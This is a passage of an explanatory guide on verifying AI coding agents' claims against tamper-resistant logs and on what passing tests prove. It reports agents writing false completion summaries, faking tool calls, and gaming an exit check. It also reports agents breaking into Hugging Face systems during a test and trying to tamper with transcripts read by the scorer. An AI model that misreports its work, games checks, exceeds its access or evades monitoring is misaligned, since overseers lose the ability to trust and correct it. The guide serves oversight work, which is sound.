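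Anthropic's results show a similar contrast. In one of its evaluations, a model summarizes a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet Fable 5 was misleading in 40 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. One likely reason is that a failed test leaves an error message in the transcript, while an unopened file leaves nothing to prompt the model to mention it.

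Newer system cards also contain broader reassurances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". That is compatible with Opus 5's 36 false claims of a full review in 100 OverclaimBench runs, because the problem wasn't new. Fable 5 made 39. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6-sol. But serious misbehaviour covers more than false reports, and many false reports might not count as serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

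*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes another way to train for honesty. OpenAI researchers rewarded a version of GPT-5 for admitting, when asked, that it had just violated instructions or policies. A user can try something similar with a model that hasn't had this training. Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

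### Whether the model is lying

None of these explanations requires the model to intend to deceive. Reinforcement learning can make false reports more common without the model planning to mislead anyone, and a model that reasons badly or has lost the evidence may just be wrong. Greenblatt suspects learned habits and rationalization more than a deliberate goal. The quick admissions suggest that the model often had the information it needed, but they don't show that it knowingly withheld that information when it wrote the report.

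Some cases look more deliberate. Greenblatt set up a check that stopped an agent from exiting until it had written a sentence declaring the whole task and checklist complete, and the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was plainly false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with the transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

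Someone deciding whether to accept a piece of work doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to mislead. If the database tables don't exist, the program will fail whether the agent lied, reasoned badly or lost track of an error message. In each case, the reader can compare the claim with the transcript in the same way. Long, tedious work and results that are difficult to check deserve the closest scrutiny. Deliberate tampering would make it more important to keep the transcript where the agent can't edit it.

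## Checking a report against the record of the work

Few people read a whole transcript before they accept the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, while the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. Since a report makes so few claims, the quickest way to check it is to look up each claim in the log.

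### One claim at a time

Suppose the archive's agent reports "Leap years fixed, all tests pass, pushed." A reader can check this in eight steps.

1. Split the report into claims that a record could confirm or refute. This one contains a repair, a test result and a delivery.
2. For each claim, write down the object, the version, the conditions and the result. For "all tests pass", that means which tests, on which saved version of the code, with what settings, and how many passed. If the report leaves one of these out, look for it in the log.
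3. Find the command in the harness's log that could have produced the result. There may not be one. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes, and the log contained no push.
4. Read the exit status and the unfiltered output. The exit status is a number that a program returns when it ends, and 0 normally means success. It isn't enough by itself, since a test run can end with 0 after skipping the tests that matter.
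5. See whether any files changed afterwards. An edit to a help page probably makes no difference, but if the agent edited isLeapYear after the last test run, the result belongs to an older version.
6. Ask what the check exercised. If the tests try only 2023 and 2024, they can't support a claim about 1900.
7. Rerun the check from a clean copy. Download the named version into an empty folder, preferably on another machine, and run the same command. This exposes a pass that depended on a file the agent never saved to the project, or on something installed only where the agent worked.
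8. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not checked.

"Not checked" applies to any claim that the record can't settle because no relevant command ran, the output is missing or the code changed later. The claim may well be true, but the verdict must never count as a pass. A person about to merge the work needs to hear "two claims supported, one not checked", because "no problems found" would hide the unchecked claim.

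The third step is stricter for some claims than for others. "I edited the file" needs only a log entry for the edit, while "The bug is fixed" needs a later check that showed the program working. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich collected were of the second kind, as were most of the unsupported claims they examined by hand. Explanations are even harder to support. Yang and colleagues suggest asking which evidence distinguishes the stated cause from other possible causes, and a successful workaround usually doesn't provide that evidence.

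A completed to-do list can't replace the log as a check, because the agent wrote the list as well as the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions in the log. Their measure is coarse because each report contains so few claims, but the finding is a reason to be suspicious of a report that matches the plan perfectly.

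Not every claim needs all eight steps. Yang and colleagues recommend putting the most effort into claims that decide whether someone merges, deploys or builds on the work. Rerunning from a clean copy is usually the most work, so it makes sense to save it for those claims.

### 225 passing tests and the wrong branch

In the pull-request case from Yang and colleagues, the agent's one-word conclusion, "Done", contained at least four claims.

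| Claim | What the record shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The merge is complete | The agent created a merge commit (a saved version that combines two lines of work) | Supported |
| The tests pass | 225 tests ran and passed | Supported |
| The result is on the server | The push succeeded, to a new branch in the project's main repository | Supported |
| The pull request is up to date | The pull request follows a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project | Contradicted |

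A branch is a named line of changes, and a pull request follows one branch in one repository. In the second step of the procedure, the reader writes down what "Done" leaves out: "this pull request, which follows the contributor's branch". This exposes the mistake, because the log shows a push to a different destination.

A reader who knows nothing about branches could also have caught the problem by opening the pull request and seeing that it still had conflicts. More tests would not have helped, because they would all have run on the merged code, which was correct but in the wrong place.

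### "Checked 236 files"

The Biome case shows why the fourth step is to ask for unfiltered output. The agent's command kept only the lines of Biome's output that contained "Checked". Before reporting "All clean", the agent had also checked the project's translations and build, and both checks succeeded.

That left the line about 236 files, where "No fixes applied" means only that Biome changed nothing. The filter had removed the other lines, including any error messages.

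The exit status may not have helped either. If the agent piped Biome's output straight to a search tool, as is usual, the shell would normally have returned the search tool's status, not Biome's. A 0 would then mean only that the search had found a line containing "Checked".

The translation and build claims are supported, and the Biome claim is not checked. A later run found a formatting error, but Yang and colleagues treat the original claim as one that the retained output never established. This is the safer reading, because files can change between runs. Biome had taken only 144 milliseconds, so the reader could have quickly settled the question at the time by running it again without the filter.

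Agents have a decent reason to filter long output, because it fills the context window. An agent can avoid losing errors by saving the full output to a file and filtering a copy, or by filtering for errors instead of the summary.

### What an automated checker catches

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, that makes this comparison automatically. It gives GPT-6 Astra the full report and the transcript up to that point. The tool picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the transcript, and returns a verdict with the relevant passages and its reasons. The researchers based its instructions on the kinds of fault they had found in admitted cases, such as evidence from the wrong version or a partial result presented as proof of the whole.

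For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had annotated. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

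| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |

Someone who simply asks a strong model to look for false claims can therefore expect it to miss about two in five of them. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which was missed with the plain request. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list of known faults, because FaithDetector also had a set procedure and output format.

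About one in thirty of the claims that FaithDetector left unflagged was unfaithful, so an unflagged claim isn't necessarily supported. The score also excludes claims that the annotators couldn't settle or failed to extract. Some false alarms occur because FaithDetector is too strict. For example, it flagged the `npm install` claim, which the annotators had accepted.

The larger uncertainty is how well the tool works in other settings. The fault categories and the test reports both come from SWE-chat, although from different sessions, and nobody has tested the tool on a company's private code.

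Other automated judges have done much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of those claims and the human coder for 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected, and rejected only 7 that the coder accepted. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that model judges in one set of tests relied on confident closing language. Before trusting such a checker, a team should mark a sample of its own reports by hand and see how often the checker agrees.

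### What the report leaves out

A report can pass all these checks and still omit something important. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the state of the work a reader can recover from an agent's reports. An agent worked on 37 known issues in open-source Python projects, with instructions to investigate, write a fix, run tests and then assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record and turned them into questions, called probes, with reference answers.

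One probe was about a change to Django. The agent had discovered that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout, but its reports didn't convey this condition. Another probe was about a failed attempt to compare the code before and after a fix to the testing tool pytest. A command had undone the agent's changes and then crashed before any test ran. The agent restored its work from a backup and later got its results, but it reported only the results. Anyone merging the Django change would want to know about the server error, but the pytest mishap probably no longer mattered.

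A model then answered the same 4,799 probes from different amounts of material.

| Material | Average length in characters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far, with the user's instructions | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible by scrolling back in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
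| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The main result is the 40.7-point gap between all the reports and the full record. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the repair, the gap at the end was still 34.8 points, even though the agent had just assessed the remaining risks.

Reading the terminal closes about half the gap, assuming the person reads all of it, but that means reading nearly four times as much text. The terminal also shortens or hides long output. Reading the complete log closes much more of the gap, and the log is still mostly as useful without the model's private reasoning, which users often can't see.

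The reports often mentioned the missing fact too vaguely. Two people separately reviewed 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated, with weighting to represent the whole set, that the report had mentioned the fact without enough detail in 55% and 59% of cases, and hadn't mentioned it at all in 42% and 34%. In one report, for example, the agent mentioned an end-to-end test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two scripts involved or explain what each did. In a follow-up on 99 such facts, adding another brief mention made no measurable difference, while adding evidence from the log raised the score by 18.9 points. The gain was 13.8 points after excluding additions that nearly contained the answer.

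The agent itself answered 93.6% of the probes correctly. So it is worth asking an agent which attempts failed, what it worked around and what could still break. Its answers are new claims that also need checking against the log, but they help the reader decide where to look.

The 40.7-point gap measures lost detail, not the share of important problems that agents conceal. Many probes were about details that a person accepting the work could do without, such as the names of scripts. But the gap was still 36.1 points on 125 probes that two models both judged useful to a supervisor. One model, HY4-preview, did the coding, wrote the probes, answered them and did much of the grading, which could have distorted the result. Separate measurements with a DeepSeek model showed a similar gap, 39.8 points. Xu and colleagues didn't choose the 37 tasks at random, and few of them were hard. On 39 further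 tasks, the gap was 46.2 points. All the readers were models, so the study can't show how often a human supervisor would have made a worse decision.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The procedure depends on a record that the agent didn't write. The harness must keep this record where the agent can't change or delete it, for example under an account that the agent has no permission to use. If the record is in the agent's working folder, the agent can edit it like any other file there. As the previous section described, some OpenAI agents have tried to tamper with their transcripts.

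According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems. One method is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Another is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An intruder who could rewrite the entire chain could recompute every fingerprint, so a copy of the newest one needs to be stored elsewhere. Access to the log also needs to be limited, since a complete record may contain personal data and credentials.

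*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's run at the boundary between the agent and the computer, so that tampering can be detected and the run can be replayed. The record leaves out the model's internal reasoning, but a reader mostly doesn't need that to check which commands ran.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tracer meant to reduce the work of searching the record. It runs beside an ordinary session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and copies the transcript unchanged. A model then groups the entries and links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it, so that a reader can trace the claim back to them. The tracer keeps the copied entries separate from the links, because the entries record what happened and the links are a model's interpretation. If a link is missing, the agent may never have run the check, or the tracer may have overlooked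 it, and a reader can tell which only from the original entries.

### A report that carries its evidence

An agent could spare its reader much of this searching. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions, and a filled-in form is still the agent's own account, so the reader should follow at least the references that matter most. Here is what the agent in the pull-request case could have written instead of "Done", using only what it knew at the time:

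| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | I merged the changes and pushed the result. |
| Object and version | The merge commit, by its ID, on the new branch in the project's main repository |
| Check and conditions | The 225 provider tests, run on the merged code before the push |
| Result | All 225 passed |
| Record | The log entries for the merge, the test run and the push |
| Not checked | Whether the pull request now contains this commit, and whether it still has conflicts |

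## What a few passing examples show about other inputs

After checking in the log that the tests ran and passed, a reader still knows only how the code handles the inputs in those tests. Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a restaurant bill. It divides the total in cents by the number of people, drops any remainder and charges each person the result. The agent tests the first three bills in this table, and the fourth comes from a customer.

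| Total in cents | People | Each pays | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 900 | 3 | 300 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 33 | 99 |

The restaurant loses a cent on the fourth bill. The function gets two-thirds of all totals wrong with three people, and nine-tenths wrong with ten.

The agent's examples missed the fault because all three totals divide evenly. People making up examples tend to pick numbers that make the answer easy to work out, which in division means numbers that leave no remainder. Adding 600 cents for three people and 2,000 for five would give two more passes but no new information. If the agent had instead picked three totals at random for a party of three, the chance of all three passing would have been only 1 in 27.

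### What a run of passes can rule out

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from those the program will receive in real use. Let p be the failure rate, the share of those inputs on which the program gives a wrong result. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, and if the draws are independent, n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

The tester doesn't know p, but a long run of passes would be unlikely if p were large. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper bound is

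p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So five passes can't rule out a program that fails on 45% of its inputs. Most programs that pass five tests are probably much better than that, and a reader who understands the code may have good reason to think so, but the five tests alone don't show it. The 95% isn't the probability that the failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how common bad programs were before testing.

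Rare faults take many tests to find. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 goes undetected in 100 random tests about 90% of the time (0.999^100 = 0.905) and in 1,000 tests about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires roughly 3,000 tests. Whether that many are worth running depends on how the code is used. A shop with 10,000 orders a day would hit this fault about ten times a day, while someone who runs a script once a month might never see it.

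A tester who has a good idea where to look can find a fault faster with hand-picked tests than with random ones. In an archive whose records are spread evenly over the years 1900 to 2026, the faulty isLeapYear function is wrong only for 1900, one year in 127. A hundred random years would miss it about 45% of the time, whereas someone who knows the rule about centuries can test 1900 first. But passing a hand-picked test like that can't be used to estimate how often the program will fail, so random tests are still useful for that.

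### Where the inputs come from

The bound holds only if the test inputs resemble those in real use. To test the bill splitter, the restaurant could draw 300 bills at random from last year's records, run the function on each and check whether the shares add up to the total. If all 300 passed, the restaurant could reasonably say that the function would fail on less than 1% of similar bills.

Taking all 300 bills from one banquet where every table seated four would be a mistake, because the draws would be far from independent. Last year's bills would also provide little evidence about parties of 40 if the restaurant only started to take them later.

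Examples from a prompt, or from the code's author, don't meet the condition. The author tests the cases that came to mind, so a case forgotten while writing the code will probably be missing from the tests too. A hundred such examples may be useful, but they don't justify saying that the failure rate is below 3%. The count also has to start again if the agent changes the code until the tests pass, because the code has then been fitted to those inputs.

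Testing with random inputs also requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is correct. For the bill splitter, adding up the shares catches this fault. But for a tax calculator, someone may have to work out 300 correct answers by hand or find an older program that everyone trusts. This is probably the main reason people settle for a few examples.

The bound also counts every failure equally, whether it is a missing cent or a salary paid twice, so a low failure rate may not be enough if the rare failures are expensive.

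### Eighty times as many tests

HumanEval, which Vempaty and colleagues used in their study of proofs, originally had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764.1 and scored 26 models on both versions. For each problem, they asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made many variants of these, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and a reference solution supplied the right answers.

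GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong. The pass rates of the worst-affected models fell by between 19.3% and 28.9% of their original value, depending on how many attempts each model got. The models are long out of date, but people still write tests much like the original ones.

In one problem, the function had to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted those elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The set happened to come out sorted with the small numbers in the original tests, but not when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

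Liu and colleagues also looked for the smallest selection of tests that would do the same job. They tried several ways of choosing which new tests to add to the original ones:

| Tests | Average number per problem | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen to run every branch that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to catch small bugs planted in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
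| Chosen to catch other models' wrong solutions | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Chosen by all three criteria | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Sixteen well-chosen tests did nearly as well as 764. Tests chosen to run every branch (each path the code can take at a decision such as an "if") did much worse. Agents and test tools often report this kind of coverage as a percentage, and it is easy to read too much into a high one. The bill splitter has no branches, so a single test that splits 100 cents among four people passes and gives 100% coverage.

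Neither 16 nor 764 can go into the formula for the bound, because Liu and colleagues chose their inputs to expose mistakes. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence of how often a program would fail in ordinary use.

Weak tests are also a problem in larger software. SWE-bench is a set of tasks built from real issues in open-source projects. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study that found that 31% of the SWE-bench patches that passed had relied on weak tests.

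### Patches that stop the crash

A user's bug report often includes one input that triggers the bug. The obvious test of a repair is to try that input again. This checks only one input, and whoever wrote the repair usually knew what it was.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) measured how far such a test can mislead, using 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. An agent wrote a patch for each bug from a description of it. The researchers then rebuilt the program, ran it ten times on the input that had triggered the bug, and ran the project's existing tests. Finally, they ran the tests that the project's maintainers had added with their own fix, which mostly cover inputs close to the one that failed.

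| Model | Triggering input no longer crashes the program | Existing tests pass | Maintainers' new tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the maintainers' new tests. Almost every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to tell the patches apart. They were written before the repair and hadn't caught the original bugs either.

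One of the bugs was in PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []), with a number and an empty list, crashed the program because PHP tried to read both endpoints as text. A cautious patch could raise an error there unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with text that contains a number, as in range(9.9, '0'). The patch rejects that call, which is included in the maintainers' new test.

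If attackers are already using the crash, a patch that blocks it but breaks a minor feature may be a good temporary measure, as long as whoever installs it knows about the broken feature. Le and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. However, an agent that reports only "The crash is fixed" doesn't tell the installer what the patch broke.

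In another experiment, Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the bug, for each of the 62 bugs in projects written in Go. Its patches stopped the crash for 59 of the bugs, up from 43 without the program, but only 30 patches passed the maintainers' new tests, up from 26. Seeing a failing example mostly helped the model fix that example.

The exact rates might not hold elsewhere. The researchers chose projects that they could build and test reliably, and excluded repairs that came without new tests, so their sample probably over-represents well-maintained software. Some of the 33 patches may also be acceptable, because a maintainer's test can be too narrow. The test results don't establish whether the maintainers would have accepted the patches.

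Vendors of automatic patching tools may quote only the first column. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking them whether they also ran the maintainers' tests and what the prompt told the agent about building and testing the code. The second question matters because in the study, those instructions alone raised the share of crashes stopped in C and C++ projects from 72% to 92%. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%.

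### Inputs that only an attacker would try

The bound doesn't apply when someone is searching for an input that fails. Suppose one input in a million wrongly gets past a login check. A few thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users might not enter it for years, but an attacker who finds it can use it to get past the check every time.

An example is html-sanitizer, a Python library that removes dangerous markup from text before a website displays it. An old version removed the markup first and then converted unusual characters to their ordinary equivalents. Someone could write a script tag in full-width characters, the wide letters and symbols that fit alongside Chinese or Japanese text. The library treated the tag as harmless text, then converted it into a working one. A random sample of readers' comments would hardly ever contain such a tag. The fix was to convert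 the characters before removing the markup.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested whether agents avoid mistakes of this kind. They took 186 features from open-source Python projects, each of which had once contained a security flaw that was later repaired. For each feature, they deleted the code and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. They then ran the project's ordinary tests of the feature (an average of 66.9 per task) and security tests based on the repair (an average of 3.5).

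Claude 4 Sonnet, in a harness called SWE-agent, did best on the ordinary tests. Its solutions passed them on 57.0% of tasks, but passed the security tests as well on only 11.8%. So about four in five of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests failed the security tests.

One of these was a password check for Django. If an account had no usable password, the agent's code returned "no" without running the slow calculation that a normal check requires. The answer was right, but it came back measurably faster than for a username that didn't exist. An attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames were real. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would have checked only the answer, not how long it took.

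*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports results for newer models on these tasks. Compagna writes for the security vendor Endor Labs, which also published earlier scores. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
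| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code (Endor Labs, March 2026) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code (Compagna) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code (Compagna) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The newest models are clearly better. Fable 5.1 was the only model on the vendor's leaderboard to get the html-sanitizer task right, and it removed some dangerous characters that the official fix left in. Even so, more than half of its working solutions were insecure.

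Compagna doesn't count a solution if the model appears to have reproduced the published repair from its training data. Without that rule, Opus 5 would score 46.4% for secure solutions and Fable 5.1 would score 41.3%. The lower scores, with the rule applied, are a better guide for private code, which has no published repair to reproduce. The first row of the table doesn't apply this rule, so it isn't strictly comparable with the newer scores. A security vendor has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code is insecure, but its results point the same way as those of Zhao and colleagues, who work mostly at universities.

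These percentages come only from tasks where a human programmer had already made a security mistake, so they don't apply to programming in general. They matter most for similar code, such as code that handles passwords, permissions or text from strangers. For such code, passing the ordinary tests is very weak evidence of security.

Asking the agent to be careful about security seems to help only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of its solutions were secure, but 50.0% worked. Newer models may respond better to such prompts.

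### Tests that reject right answers

Tests can also fail code that does what the person asked for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks taken from the history of real projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%) broken.

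Some of the tests checked for details that the task description never mentioned. In other tasks, the description left out a requirement or pointed to the wrong behaviour. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space and the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

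The audit also found tests so weak that they let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. Strict and weak tests partly cancel out in an overall score, but that doesn't help someone judging one piece of work.

The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. Copying could explain others, since The Decoder reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

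OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older set, SWE-bench Verified, which had a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's earlier audit of the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of those tasks, or about a sixth of the whole set, the tests rejected correct solutions.

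Tests written for one repair are especially likely to be too strict, because their author had only that repair in mind. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on one way of writing the code. Compagna still found a few tasks whose tests were too strict and left those tasks out of his scores.

The software that runs the tests can cause false failures too. In the patching study, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a framework for building websites, and added a test. The maintainers had changed the same test file, so the researchers' system couldn't insert the maintainers' version and recorded a failure. Clashes like this affected up to about 32% of the cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

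Even the reference solutions can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164. One was supposed to recognize valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed the mistake.

When a test fails, the reader should check the request to see whether the code or the test is wrong. If the request specifies one space and the test expects two, the test needs to change. But the agent whose code failed shouldn't decide that, because changing the test is often the easiest way to make the code pass.

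## Tests that the model wrote or could see

The bill splitter in the previous section loses a cent when three people split 100 cents, a bill the agent hadn't tested. Suppose the agent now adds a test for that bill, with 33, 33, 33 as the expected result. The function returns those amounts, so the test passes. The agent has tried the input that exposes the fault, and its report that the tests pass is accurate, but the restaurant still loses the cent.

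Even when the test inputs are good, how much you can trust a pass depends on who worked out the expected answers and what the agent did to get the pass.

### Two ways to arrive at 33, 33, 33

The agent may have taken "split equally" to mean that everyone pays the same whole number of cents, and used that reading both to write the function and to work out the expected answer. The code and the test would then share the same misunderstanding. Or the agent may have run the function, seen 33, 33, 33 and copied the result into the test without working out what the three people should pay. Either way, the test can't fail unless somebody changes the code.

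More tests of this kind don't help. If the agent drew 300 random bills for parties of three and computed the expected shares with the same division, all 300 would pass. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1%, even though the function gets two-thirds of those bills wrong.

Having someone else write the tests helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ from the developer's. Suppose a developer drops the remainder in one out of ten functions that split a bill, and a colleague who writes the tests from the request alone makes the same mistake equally often. If their mistakes are independent, both make it one time in 100, so tests that include a bill that doesn't divide evenly expose nine out of ten faulty functions. If one agent writes both the code and the tests from a single reading of the request, it makes the mistake in both or in neither, and the tests expose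 none of the faulty functions. Two colleagues would probably fall between these cases, because an ambiguous request can mislead them both.

A test like this will also fail if someone later fixes the function so that one person pays 34 cents, and an agent told to make every test pass may then undo the fix.

### Whether tests written by models find faults

Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* measures how well models find faults in programs that mostly work. It has 173 cases from 76 programming puzzles, and the median faulty solution has a success rate of 71%. Salesforce told 12 models that a program contained a bug and asked each for a test that would expose it. On average, 86.4% of the test inputs were valid for the puzzle, but only 61.3% of the tests exposed the bug. The best reported result was 80%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

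Most of the difficulty was in choosing the input. Once a model had found an input on which the program went wrong, it usually predicted the right output too, and wrong predictions lowered the score by only about 2 points. But a model can more easily get the expected output wrong for a request to split a bill because, unlike a programming puzzle, the request doesn't specify exactly what the output should be.

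When the models had to decide whether a program was faulty before writing the test, average success fell to just under 50%. An agent that has just written a function is in much the same position, since nobody has told it that there is a bug. Salesforce also found that a test which misses the fault can make a repair worse, because the model relies on the test and changes the wrong code.

Results are lower for real projects. *REAgent* (2026) examines whether models can write tests for reported issues in existing software. A set of tests counted as correct if it reproduced the bug, passed once the project's official repair was applied, and had no failing checks of existing behaviour. When the models wrote tests without guidance, 12.97% were correct. With a method that starts from the requirements, the averages ranged from 23.44% to 46.41%. Some of the rejected tests may have been based on a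 reasonable reading of the issue that conflicted with a detail of the official repair, but this is unlikely to explain all the rejections.

*REAgent* argues that even imperfect tests substantially improve an agent's work. The largest direct comparison gives less reason for optimism. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. How often a model wrote tests had little to do with how often it succeeded:

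| Model | Tasks where it wrote a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them to encourage or discourage writing new test files. This made the agent start or stop writing test files on 36.8% to 93.2% of the tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by no more than 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

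One reason may be that the test files contained many more print statements than assertions. An assertion checks a condition, such as "the shares add up to 100", and stops the program with an error if the condition is false, while a print statement only displays a value. A test file that prints 33, 33, 33 ends normally even if those values are wrong, so the agent has to notice the error in the output. Someone who sees in the log that a test file ran without errors should therefore open the file and check whether it contains any assertions.

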